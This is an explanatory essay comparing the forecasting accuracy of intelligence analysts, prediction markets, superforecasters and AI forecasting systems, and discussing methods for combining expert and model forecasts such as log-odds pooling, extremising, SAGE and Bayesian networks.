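The analysts' main fault was caution. Their forecasts of 75% should have been about 90%, and their forecasts of 25% about 10%. Mandel and Barnes showed that making the finished forecasts more extreme in this way would have cut the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They warn other agencies not to copy the adjustment without first studying their own forecasts.

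In a reply, *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) suspected that the questions were easy. More than half of the forecasts earned a nearly perfect score of 0 or 0.01, and 96% of them concerned events less than a year ahead. One published example was that two countries were very unlikely to start an offensive war in the next six months, which most newspaper readers would have got right. Experts rated the difficulty of each question, but only afterwards, when they could have known the answer. The 0.240 benchmark does not show whether the questions were easy, because a mixture of obvious yeses and obvious noes would produce the same figure.

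*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) examined another 3,622 Canadian forecasts, 2,013 of which could be scored, and again found the analysts well calibrated but too cautious. The analysts did as well on the key judgements of their reports as on the rest, which is evidence against the idea that trivial forecasts had inflated the score. I expect key judgements are more important than the average forecast, but important questions can still be easy, so easy questions may still have inflated the score.

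### American reports against an internal market

American analysts look much worse in the most comparable study, although part of the difference comes from how the researchers obtained the probabilities. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 reports published between October 2012 and May 2014. Each report expressed in words the consensus of leading specialists from several agencies. Five other experienced analysts read the reports and wrote down the probability that each forecast seemed to imply.

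The US intelligence agencies ran a prediction market for their own staff. Participants used points instead of money to buy and sell shares in an outcome, and the share price served as the group's probability. On average, the market's probability was 0.302 away from the outcome (counted as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't), compared with 0.416 for the probability implied by the reports.

The market had more recent information than the reports, but this does not seem to explain its lead. The questions were posted at least 13 days, and sometimes several months, after the reports came out. If newer information explained the lead, the lead should have grown with the delay. Instead, it was 0.170 on questions posted within 35 days and only 0.017 on those posted after more than 50 days.

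A better objection concerns the readers. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, pointed out that they had to write down their own forecast just before estimating what the report implied, and that the two numbers were strongly correlated. Some correlation is inevitable, because both numbers concern the same events. But Mandel also calculated Brier scores that the original article had not reported:

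| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market | 0.188 |
| Reader's own, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| What the reader took the report to imply | 0.252 |
| The same, allowing for later events | 0.238 |
| Reader's own, after reading the report | 0.150 |

The readers, working alone, were about as accurate as the market. They were unlikely to be much better than the specialists whom the government had chosen to write the reports, so the 0.252 probably includes a good deal of error from translating words into numbers. When two or more readers judged the same forecast, their estimates differed by at least 50 percentage points in 22 of 83 cases. The questions made the readers' task harder. In a fictional example that Stastny and Lehner give, the report says that a country will be "more at risk" of widespread violence, and the question is whether two groups will fight a battle that kills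 at least 100 people within a week. The report's authors never considered that threshold, so a reader can only guess what the report implies about it.

The market also did poorly. The study's calibration figures imply that only 18 of the 99 events happened. A forecaster who said 18% every time would have scored about 0.15, and one who said 0% every time would have scored about 0.18, slightly better than the market. The comparison is rough, because nobody could have known the 18% in advance and Mandel's averages count a question more than once if several readers answered it. Market participants saw the exact wording of most questions but still overestimated how likely the events were. Of the 15 events they rated 60% to 80% likely, four happened.

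The reports' explanations may have been more useful than their forecasts. In 37 cases, a reader moved away from a report's conclusion after reading it, and in 32 of those the reader's forecast improved. Someone who reads why a government is in trouble can sometimes predict what will follow more accurately than the people who wrote the report.

### What the IARPA tournament did and did not show

The best-known claim about analysts' accuracy is that talented amateurs beat them by 30%, even though the analysts had classified information. The claim comes from a tournament run in the early 2010s by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds experimental research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA picked five university and industry teams to compete, as members of one team recall in Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*. The Good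 Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won.

The project recruited volunteers, trained some of them, put some in teams, and combined their forecasts. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made about 199 events over two years. The participants knew more about politics and scored higher on intelligence tests than the general public. The project called its most accurate forecasters "superforecasters". Tetlock and Mellers write that, over similar periods, their best teams had Brier scores close to those of the Canadian analysts, though on different questions.

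The 30% figure comes from comparing the project's pooled forecasts with prices on the intelligence agencies' internal market across 139 questions. The pooled forecasts had about a third less error. They came from a part of the project with thousands of participants, only a fraction of whom were superforecasters, so this was not a pool of superforecasters, as Oliver, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out.

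Analysts joined the market if they liked forecasting and chose what to trade, so they were not necessarily the government's experts on each question. A specialist on Iran might have been guessing about Venezuela between other tasks. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, acknowledges in *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community* that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Leech and Yagudin, 2022) reviewed the studies and found strong evidence that top forecasters beat the general public and simple models, but not that they beat analysts with classified information.

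A good method of combining outsiders' opinions beat a market whose members worked on a classified network, so access to secrets did not give the market a decisive advantage on those questions. But the result compares two crowds, and it provides little evidence of how a desk officer who has followed one army for ten years would compare with either.

### Models built to forecast conflict

Several organisations now run models that do much the same job as ICEWS, the Pentagon's crisis-warning programme, but with better data. The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026) describes three of the most prominent.

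The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), led by Håvard Hegre at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, has users in the UN Development Programme and the EU's diplomatic service. CAST belongs to ACLED, a non-profit organisation that pays about 150 researchers around the world to record battles, riots and attacks on civilians. CAST combines these records with indicators such as infant mortality to forecast political violence up to six months ahead. Its makers often cite its forecast for the Brazilian state of Ceará in July 2023, which correctly predicted two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings.

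RAND, an American think tank, completed the third system, Integrated Strategic Forecasting, in February 2026. In May it gave a 20% chance that Iran's regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of the year, a higher figure than many experts would have given. RAND made this forecast for the magazine without classified intelligence or the human vetting that is usual when a government agency commissions a forecast.

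These examples provide very little evidence about accuracy. The Economist reports no Brier score for any of the three systems, and ACLED chose the Ceará example itself. The Iranian forecast is a single case, so its outcome will be weak evidence either way. Comparing the new system with a human crowd answering the same questions would have been useful. RAND had a crowd of 3,433 forecasters, with 298 scored questions, but it has closed the programme.

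Corrado Scognamillo of the UN Development Programme's crisis-risk unit told The Economist that his team finds only three public models useful, including CAST and VIEWS, and only where violence has already begun. He considers all the models unreliable for predicting the start of a new conflict.

### Why onsets are so hard

Katayoun Kishi, ACLED's chief data scientist, says the best predictor of conflict is past conflict. A place that had six battles last month has armed groups, weapons and grievances, so it will probably have more battles next month. A model that has learned little more than this will be right most of the time. But in a country at peace, the model has no recent fighting to base a forecast on, and the outcome may depend on a decision that a few officers have not yet made. Scognamillo adds that the available data often miss what triggers a crisis. Growing inequality may matter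 less than a change in how people see it, which economic statistics do not record.

There are also few onsets to learn from, and their rarity spoils the warnings even of a model that has learned a lot. Suppose that 2% of countries see a new conflict in a given year. A model catches 80% of these onsets and wrongly flags 10% of the other countries. Over 1,000 country-years, the results would be:

| | Onset | No onset | Total |
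|---|---|---|---|
| Model warns | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Model does not warn | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 warnings (14%) are right. The share of peaceful countries wrongly flagged would have to fall from 10% to 1.6% for half of the warnings to be right.

The same model would appear very accurate in places already at war. If violence continues in 800 out of 1,000 such places, the model correctly flags 640 of them and wrongly flags 20 of the other 200, so 97% of its warnings are right, even though it is no better at telling one case from another. If a developer reports one accuracy figure for both kinds of place, that figure mostly reflects how many of them were already violent.

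Warnings that are right 14% of the time can still help a manager with too few analysts decide where to assign them, because the risk is seven times the average in a flagged country and less than 0.5% in an unflagged one. The manager would have to accept that about six in seven warnings will be false alarms.

This kind of skill barely improves a forecaster's Brier score. Someone who says 2% for every country scores 0.0196. Someone who uses the model perfectly, saying 14% for flagged countries and 0.45% for the rest, scores 0.0177. The improvement is less than 0.002, far smaller than the differences people argue about in forecasting contests, although the model has flagged four-fifths of the coming wars. A good average score over many kinds of question is therefore weak evidence that a model, or an analyst, can predict a new conflict.

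### Language models on live questions

Language models are much less specialised. A program gives the model a question and recent news about it, asks for a probability, usually several times, and combines the answers. The prompt the forecasting site Metaculus uses for its own test bots is about 30 lines long. It has instructions to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario that leads to "yes" and another that leads to "no".

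Metaculus runs the cleanest comparison of bots with skilled people. It gives ten professional forecasters, chosen for their record on the site, a sample of the bots' questions and hides their answers from the bots. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports 99 shared questions for the spring 2026 season. The professionals had three days for each question and could confer, while the bots answered in the last hour and a half. Metaculus compared the professionals' combined forecast with the combined forecast of the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions.

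On a yes-or-no question that turns out "yes", the bots' score is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* is their probability and *p* the professionals'. Zero means a tie. If the professionals gave the true outcome 50%, a score of −20 would mean that the bots gave it 41%, and −0.26 would mean 49.9%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published the latest figure on 1 December:

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | Statistically significant? |
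|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The professionals' lead over the bots has almost disappeared in a little over a year. Individual professionals still do better than individual bots. Four of the ten beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Combining more bots did not help, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

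The other main contest is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions are "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as share prices and ACLED's conflict records, and half are "market" questions taken from prediction sites. In October 2025 the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, against 0.081 for superforecasters. By the spring of 2026 the gap was 0.017, and *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated that it would close in November. But in July the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from the start-up Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were already statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above them on market questions.

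That announcement annoyed Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer. Its reply, *Not So Fast*, points out that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, whereas they normally work in teams. The models have since answered different questions, and ForecastBench compares the two by adjusting statistically for difficulty. The institute says this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. According to *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's data from August, the human side of the comparison includes only 57 resolved market questions, which together count for as much as 521 dataset questions. One superforecaster, quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, added that if enough systems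 enter every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human mark by chance.

These criticisms of ForecastBench are fair, but they do not apply to Metaculus, where people and bots answer the same questions in the same week and the people can talk to one another. In July Good Judgment cited Metaculus as a contest that professionals were winning by a large margin, but the results of the two 2026 seasons no longer support that claim.

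A third result also favours models. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and that other AI systems came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winner, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The people who enter the cup are not always the world's best forecasters, and one cup is a small sample. But a model does not have to be better than people to be worth using, because a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one of the AI firms delivers one in ten minutes for a few dollars.

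On public questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. As recently as July 2025, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* found that the leading models were much less accurate than experts, though more accurate than the ordinary crowd.

It is less clear how far this carries over to an intelligence desk. Typical Metaculus questions ask how many cars Tesla will deliver or whether OpenAI will file for a stock-market listing, and Good Judgment complains that ForecastBench counts a question about goals at the World Cup as a "market" question. Few contest questions concern coups in countries with hardly any press. The overall scores do not show how well the systems predict onsets, and the arithmetic above suggests that the scores would be much the same whether the systems predicted them well or badly.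 There is also little evidence about forecasts several years ahead, because competent AI forecasters have not existed for long enough.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison requires models and analysts to answer the same questions. The Canadian analysts' Brier score of 0.074 is better than the 0.081 that superforecasters scored on ForecastBench, but the analysts' questions may have been easier. Someone who isn't competing should also choose the questions, before anyone knows which will be easy.

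For a fair comparison, models and analysts must make their forecasts on the same date. A model that forecasts an election a week after the analyst's report went to print can use another week of polls. In Stastny and Lehner's study, readers' estimates of what the reports implied improved slightly, from 0.252 to 0.238, when the readers took later events into account.

A forecasting test is fair only if the model has not seen the outcome. Developers like to test on past events because they get the results at once, but a language model may have read about those events in training, and telling it to forget them does not work. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review based on 11 Metaculus analyses, cites an experiment in which models that pretended not to know an outcome had Brier scores 52% apart from those of models that really did not know. Search engines can also leak the outcome by returning an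 article with the wrong date. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that its system was statistically level with superforecasters on ForecastBench. The Metaculus review notes that the test used two past rounds, in which the system scored 0.108 and the people 0.111, and that the system's developers found leaked information in 1.65% of its search results. The review does not treat this or any other test on past events as having established parity. The live results of 2026 are more convincing because nobody knew the answers when the bots made their forecasts.

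A model's score can also reflect other people's forecasts, which is a subtler kind of leak. Good Judgment says that GPT-4.5's answers on ForecastBench had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. A system that copies the market will score about as well as the market, and using a publicly available price isn't dishonest. But an analyst's question about whether a particular general will stay loyal to a president has no market price, so a system that relies on copying would lose its main source.

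Finally, analysts and models need the same access to classified information, or the test has to measure how much that information improves forecasts. The obvious design has four groups, with analysts and a model each answering once from public sources and once with the classified file. If the model with public sources matched the analysts with the file, the agency would learn about the value of the intelligence it collects as well as the skill of its analysts. Mandel proposed a simpler trial in 2019, in which analysts would answer a set of questions by their usual methods, some in the seven official phrases and some in numbers, while traders in the internal market answered the same ones. Mandel thought this trial would be easy to design and that the real obstacle was that agencies rarely allow such tests.

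The trial would also have to be large. In Stastny and Lehner's data, the difference between the market's squared error and the reports' had a standard deviation of about 0.31 across forecasts (calculated from Mandel's test statistics). With that much noise, a trial would need about 1,900 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.02 in Brier score, the size of the gap between the best model and the superforecasters in October 2025. Metaculus had 99 shared questions in the spring, so its finding of "no significant difference" is compatible with a small lead for either side.

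### Questions nobody can score

Even a perfect trial of models against analysts would cover less than half of what analysts write. Mandel and Barnes sorted 3,881 judgements from the Canadian reports. A quarter were explanations, such as why a government had acted as it did, and 15% were conditional forecasts of the form "if X happens, Y is likely". The remaining 60% were unconditional forecasts, but about a sixth of those used words such as "could" or "might", which were too vague to convert to a probability. In a fifth of the rest, the outcome was ambiguous. That left 1,562 judgements, 40% of the total, with both a probability and a clear outcome.

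Clearer wording would make it possible to score many of the vague forecasts, but not the others. There may never be evidence to settle an explanation of a leader's motives. A conditional forecast can be scored if the condition comes true, but if the president decides against sanctions, nobody will find out how the other side would have responded to them. Policymakers constantly ask conditional questions, and the models' record is weakest on these. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, says that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that specialists consulted for the article still thought the systems were worse than top superforecasters at such questions. The institute is preparing a new test.

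Some forecasts have an outcome to score them against, but the score is misleading. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of a question about a deadly clash between China and Japan. If no clash occurs, a forecaster who said 2% scores better than one who said 20%, even if two ships came within seconds of firing. A warning can also change the event. If an analyst says that a coup is 70% likely, and the analyst's government then quietly talks the plotters out of it, the forecast will get a poor score of 0.49, though it may have been the most useful of the year. Scognamillo worries that a regime could read a forecast of unrest and crack down before anything has happened. The model would then score worse if the crackdown prevented the unrest, and better if the crackdown caused it.

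## How can an expert's forecast be combined with a model's?

The best AI systems and the best human forecasters now do about equally well on public questions, so an agency with both has little reason to discard either. If they go wrong on different questions, a combined forecast can be more accurate than either alone.

Suppose an analyst gives the ruling party in country Y a 20% chance of losing its majority and a model puts the chance at 60%. The agency could let the analyst read the model's output and adjust the forecast. It could also combine the two numbers by a fixed rule, or use a Bayesian network to estimate the chance from how often similar pairs of forecasts came before a lost majority. Another option is to put the question on a platform that shows many people the model's forecast, collects their own forecasts, and gives more weight to people with a good record.

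### Pooling by a fixed rule

The simplest rule is a plain average. If *p* is the expert's probability and *q* the model's, the pooled forecast is (*p* + *q*)/2, which here is 40%. A weighted average, *wp* + (1 − *w*)*q*, lets the agency give one forecast more weight than the other. With three-quarters of the weight on the expert's, the result is 30%.

The main alternative is to average log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

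*L* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0. The expert's 20% becomes −1.39 and the model's 60% becomes 0.41, so their average is −0.49. Converting back with *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−*L*) gives a combined forecast of 38%.

Extremising then multiplies the pooled log-odds by a factor greater than 1, which pushes the forecast away from 50%. With a factor of 1.5, log-odds of −0.49 become −0.74, a probability of 32%.

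| Expert | Model | Plain average | Log-odds average | Log-odds average extremised by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 40% | 38% | 32% |
| 1% | 50% | 25.5% | 9% | 3% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 89% |

The choice between the two averages makes little difference in the first row but a large one in the second. An expert who says 1% is claiming to know a lot, and the log-odds average gives that forecast more influence. This makes the combined forecast more accurate if the expert really does know, but much less accurate if the expert is overconfident. A forecast of exactly 0% has infinitely negative log-odds and would pull the average to 0% whatever the other forecasts were, so people who use the method usually raise such forecasts to something like 0.1%.

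The third row shows the case for extremising. Suppose the expert reached 80% from intercepted messages and the model reached it from 20 years of economic data. Each forecast is short of certainty partly because it lacks the other's evidence. Someone with both kinds of evidence should be surer than 80%, but any average of the two forecasts is still 80%.

The right factor depends on who is forecasting. The Canadian intelligence analysts whose 75% forecasts should have been about 90% needed a factor of 2 even before anyone pooled their forecasts. Overconfident forecasters need a factor below 1. An agency therefore has to estimate the factor from its own analysts' past forecasts, which it can do only if it has scored them.

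Extremising can also mislead because it treats 50% as the forecast of someone who knows nothing about the case. If parties like the one in Y lose one election in ten, that person should say 10%. Both forecasts are higher than that, so both reflect evidence that the party is in trouble. The expert's evidence raised the odds from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, and the model's raised them from 1/9 to 3/2, a factor of 13.5. If the two sets of evidence are entirely separate, the combined odds are 1/9 × 2.25 × 13.5, or about 3.4, a probability of 77%. Extremising from 50% gave 32%, so the two methods give opposite answers on whether the party will probably keep its majority.

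The 77% is too high if the expert and the model used some of the same evidence, as they usually do. But the calculation still shows that an agency needs to ask what each forecaster started from before it can choose a sensible pooling rule.

### Errors in common

Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose two forecasts have errors with the same variance, and the correlation between the errors is *r*. The variance of the average's error is then (1 + *r*)/2 times that of either forecast. Averaging therefore halves the variance if the errors are uncorrelated, but reduces it by only 10% if *r* is 0.8.

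Adding more forecasters of the same kind doesn't solve this. With *n* forecasters, the share of the variance that remains is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. At *r* = 0.8, ten forecasters leave 82% of the variance and a thousand leave just over 80%.

An expert and a model are especially likely to share errors when the expert also supplied the model's inputs, as experts did for Policon and Senturion. If the specialist on Y has overlooked a faction in the army, both forecasts will ignore it. Their agreement then looks like confirmation, and extremising would push the pooled forecast further in the wrong direction. An agency can reduce the problem by having one specialist supply the inputs and another make the independent forecast, though the two may still share errors if they have read the same cables.

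*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) reports that forecasts improved significantly when three different leading language models reviewed one another's work, but not when the reviewers were copies of the same model.

### A worse forecaster can still help

It is tempting to choose whichever forecaster has the better record and ignore the other. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, show why this is a mistake. They start from an existing forecast *g*, add a model's forecast *f*, and move some fraction *λ* of the way from one to the other:

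*h* = *g* + *λ*(*f* − *g*)

The best *λ* depends on whether the model's forecast tends to differ from the existing one in the right direction. If the existing forecast is usually too high when the model's is lower and too low when the model's is higher, moving it towards the model's forecast reduces the error, even if the model is less accurate overall.

Suppose an expert's Brier score is 0.080 and a model's is 0.100, so the model is 25% worse. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the best weight on the model is about 23%, and the pool scores 0.078. A plain average scores 0.081, slightly worse than the expert alone. If the correlation is 0.9, the model is practically useless. (These figures are invented and assume that neither forecaster is biased.)

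Tiwari and colleagues found roughly this pattern in real data. They took 4,974 resolved yes-or-no questions that already had a forecast from a prediction market, a crowd or a statistical model, and asked four language models for forecasts without letting them search the news. The best language model's Brier score was 25% worse than the existing forecasts' score. Even so, pooling the forecasts with weights fitted to earlier questions improved on the existing forecasts' score by 3.35%, from 0.0757 to 0.0732.

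The models helped most where few people had forecast. The language models had a net weight of 20% in the pool for the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation, compared with 3% for the quarter with the most. An intelligence desk with one specialist on a country looks more like the low-participation questions, so pooling might help it more than a busy market, although nobody has tested this on analysts.

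The improvement is small and somewhat uncertain. A later test on 1,173 new questions found an improvement of similar size, but it was not statistically significant. The models also produced all their forecasts after the events, though with safeguards against their having already read about the outcomes. They were much weaker than today's models, so a current model's forecast should probably get more weight.

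When the researchers showed the language model the existing forecast before asking for its own, the possible gain from pooling fell by about half, from 0.0015 to 0.0007. The model had presumably moved towards the number it was shown, which left less disagreement to learn from. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) likewise found no measurable benefit from including the human forecast in the prompt. Analysts are probably influenced in the same way, so if an agency means to pool the two forecasts, the analyst should write down a number before seeing the model's.

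### SAGE

IARPA, which ran the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won, later held a Hybrid Forecasting Competition to test whether machines could improve a crowd's forecasts. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes one entry, a platform called SAGE.

The trial ran from April to November 2019 and covered 398 questions about politics, disease, economics and other subjects. The organisers recruited forecasters from an online marketplace for casual work and paid them $20 a week for at least five forecasts. The researchers randomly assigned the 547 forecasters on SAGE to three groups. One group saw charts of past data, another saw the charts and a model's forecast, and the third could also adjust the model. A control group of 538 people from the same pool forecast on a separate platform without charts or models.

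Most of SAGE's models were simple statistical ones that extrapolated a series, such as an exchange rate, from its past values. They did not simulate anyone's decisions. SAGE's results are therefore evidence about combining human and machine forecasts in general, and only indirect evidence about political simulations.

At any moment, SAGE kept the most recent 40% of forecasts on a question and gave less weight to the older ones among them. It gave more weight to people who had good records, updated often in small steps, or explained their reasons more fully. It then added the model's forecast. In the most successful version, the model counted as eight average forecasters on questions with a data series and as four on the others. On a question with a data series, the model therefore had a tenth of the weight if 72 average people had forecast, and half if only eight had.

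This is sensible because the model has the most influence when there are few human forecasters. But the number eight applies to casual workers forecasting things like exchange rates. If an agency used it for a single analyst, the model would get eight-ninths of the weight and the forecast for Y would be 56%. That would be unreasonable without evidence that the analyst was no better than the average casual worker.

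SAGE's best official method had a Brier score of 0.3065 on a scale from 0 to 2, about 10% better than the control's best score of 0.3398. Benjamin and colleagues present this as a win for the hybrid system, but SAGE's method also used the control group's forecasts, so it pooled forecasts from up to 1,085 people, compared with 538 for the control.

In their own breakdown, applying SAGE's pooling rule to the control group's forecasts alone would have produced 31% of the advantage, and applying it to both groups' forecasts would have produced 97%. The increase, about two-thirds of the advantage, came from adding SAGE's own forecasters. Adding the model's forecasts to the pool supplied the last 3%. The model may also have helped indirectly, because some of SAGE's forecasters had seen it, but a second crowd of the same size might have improved the score without any model.

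A separate analysis of the questions where the strongest model was available found more favourable results. Pooled forecasts from people who could see a model's forecast were 6% better than those from people who could not, and adding the model to the pool improved the score by a further 2% to 3%. Neither effect was statistically significant on its own. Among individuals, only the more skilled forecasters benefited from seeing the model. People who could adjust the model hardly ever did.

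The most encouraging result is that people and models often failed on different questions. Across 153 questions, the correlation between the best model's scores and those of the human pool was only 0.3. A score records the size of an error but not its direction, so this isn't quite the *r* in the formula above, but it suggests that combining the forecasts could have improved accuracy. The researchers then looked for features of a question that would show in advance whether to trust the people or the model, and found no clear ones.

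SAGE's larger advantage may be that it can cover more questions. The researchers deleted forecasters at random to imitate a crowd spread thinly over many questions, and the pools that included the model lost less accuracy than those without it. They also tested dropping the worst forecasters as results came in. This improved the score of a simple average from 0.397 to 0.376 with only 61% of the forecasts, so an agency could probably gain as much from scoring its forecasters as from buying a model.

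Few agencies have acted on such results. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, says that the intelligence community has invested heavily in crowd forecasting research but has struggled to use it in making decisions.

### Bayesian networks

A fixed rule combines every pair of forecasts in the same way, whereas a Bayesian network can learn that the expert is reliable on some kinds of question and the model on others. The network consists of a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which, and a table of probabilities for each variable.

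In the simplest network for country Y, arrows run from the expert's forecast and the model's forecast to the result. Suppose that in 40 past elections the expert put the ruling party's chance of losing between 10% and 30%, the model's forecast was between 50% and 70%, and the party lost 14 times. For a new election with forecasts in the same ranges, the network would give a 14/40, or 35%, chance of losing. The designer can also add an arrow from the expert's ratings to the model's output, so that the network doesn't count the same opinion twice.

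The drawback is that filling the tables takes many past cases. If the expert's forecast and the model's forecast each fall into one of ten ranges, there are 100 combinations, and 300 past elections would give an average of three for each. No agency has forecasts from the same expert and the same model for 300 comparable elections.

Matthew Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, tested networks on a far larger record, 694,442 forecasts that 9,480 people made on 303 questions for the Good Judgment Project. The record included no machine forecasts. For each human forecast, Martin used the networks to predict the outcome from up to four inputs: the forecast itself, its distance from the consensus, the number of days left and the person's past accuracy.

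The benchmark was the consensus forecast. The formula for it averaged the most recent 72% of forecasts, weighted by each person's accuracy and frequency of updating, so that the worst record got a tenth of the weight of the best. The formula then extremised the average (moved it closer to 0% or 100%) by a factor of 1.5.

The formula had the highest ranking score, at 0.985, compared with 0.94 for the best network and 0.84 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The Duke team reported the same measure for its ICEWS models. Adding the days left and the person's past accuracy didn't help the networks.

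Part of the explanation is that Martin had to sort each variable into a few ranges, which discards information. Cutting the forecasts from 120 ranges to 10 lost about 40% of the information they held about the other variables. The networks were also given the size of the gap between a forecast and the consensus but not its direction, so a forecast of 60% with a gap of 20 points could mean a consensus of 40% or of 80%. The test therefore doesn't rule out that a network given the consensus itself could improve on it. Still, SAGE's team also found that simple pooling rules usually beat complicated ones, and Tiwari and colleagues found no significant difference between their simple pool and four more flexible methods, so an agency with a short record should start with a weighted average.

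### Letting an AI agent weigh the evidence

A newer option is to give an AI agent all the material and ask it for a forecast. Unlike a formula, the agent can read the experts' comments, run its own calculations and explain its choices. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, tested whether an agent's answer depends only on the evidence.

Yang built artificial files, each containing 843 records about a possible attack in 2028: 31 historical cases, 76 expert assessments and 736 simulation runs, with scores for quality or relevance. The agents had to estimate the probability that the attacker would win decisively and say whether it was above 50%. The true probability was always 58%, but some sources indicated a figure above 50% and others a figure below it.

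The combined forecast from such a file depends heavily on the weights. Suppose that the historical cases average 35%, the experts 45% and the simulation runs 62% (invented figures). Weighting every record equally gives 59%, because the simulation supplies 87% of the records, while weighting the three sources equally gives 47%. Weighting by source is easier to defend, because the 736 runs come from one simulation and share its assumptions, so they aren't independent opinions.

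Yang gave four agents the same numbers under three sets of country names. China was attacking Taiwan in the first, Turkey was attacking Cyprus in the second, and the countries were called A and B in the third. Each agent worked through ten versions of the data five times under each set of names, for a total of 600 runs. When asked separately beforehand, the agents had rated a Turkish victory as more likely than a Chinese one.

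The agents' forecasts moved in the same direction. They gave the attacker a higher probability when the countries were named Turkey and Cyprus than when they were named China and Taiwan, although every number in the file was the same. GPT-5.6 Sol was a partial exception, because its yes-or-no answers did not change with the names.

This isn't necessarily an error, because a human specialist would also treat Taiwan differently from an anonymous island, often rightly. But the agency asked what the file showed and got an answer that mixed the file with the agent's prior opinion in unknown proportions. If the 76 experts had already allowed for the strength of Taiwan's allies, the agent may have counted it again. If the analyst then averages the agent's answer with their own, the errors in the two may be correlated because the agent and the analyst have read some of the same material about Taiwan.

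Clearer instructions may reduce the effect of an agent's prior assumptions. In a medical version of the experiment, one agent, GLM-5.2, reported harm from alcohol in every run but harm from a vaccine in only 12% of runs on the same data. After Yang specified which effect to estimate and which measurements came after the exposure, the vaccine figure rose to 46%. For a political forecast, an agency could decide beforehand how much weight to give each kind of source. It could then run the agent with and without the countries' names and attribute any difference between the two answers to the agent's prior assumptions.

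### When should the expert override the formula?

Most analysts would prefer to see the model's 60% and decide for themselves how to use it. Psychologists have argued about this approach since 1954, when Paul Meehl of the University of Minnesota published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl compared two ways of combining information about a person to predict, for example, whether a prisoner would reoffend. In clinical prediction, a professional decides by thinking the case over. In mechanical prediction, a formula or table produces the conclusion, so anyone who applies it to the same facts gets the same answer.

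The distinction concerns how people combine the facts, not where the facts come from. A weighted mean of experts' ratings is therefore mechanical in Meehl's sense, even though every rating is a judgement.

Meehl's 1996 preface, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, cites a review of 136 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of formulas. No more than 5% of the studies favoured the clinician. Many of the rest were ties, but a tie is still a reason to use the formula, because it is cheaper.

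To replace a group's rate with a different figure for one of its members, a forecaster needs a fact that separates that member from the others. The standard objection to using the group's rate, which the psychologist Gordon Allport made in the 1940s, is that every person is unique. If 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so, since he may be certain to reoffend or certain not to. Analysts say much the same about countries. The objection is correct about the individual, but it doesn't give the forecaster a figure to use instead of 80%.

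Meehl gave a famous example of a fact that a formula misses. A formula puts the chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight at 90%, but then someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Broken legs are too rare to appear in the data, so the formula has no variable for them, and a sensible person would disregard its estimate.

In the election in Y, a broken leg might be the news that the president had a stroke this morning. The fact is easy to confirm, its effect is large and obvious, and the model doesn't include it. By contrast, the claim that "this president is unusually cunning" is hard to check, the model's ratings may already reflect it, and an analyst could say it about most presidents who have lasted 20 years.

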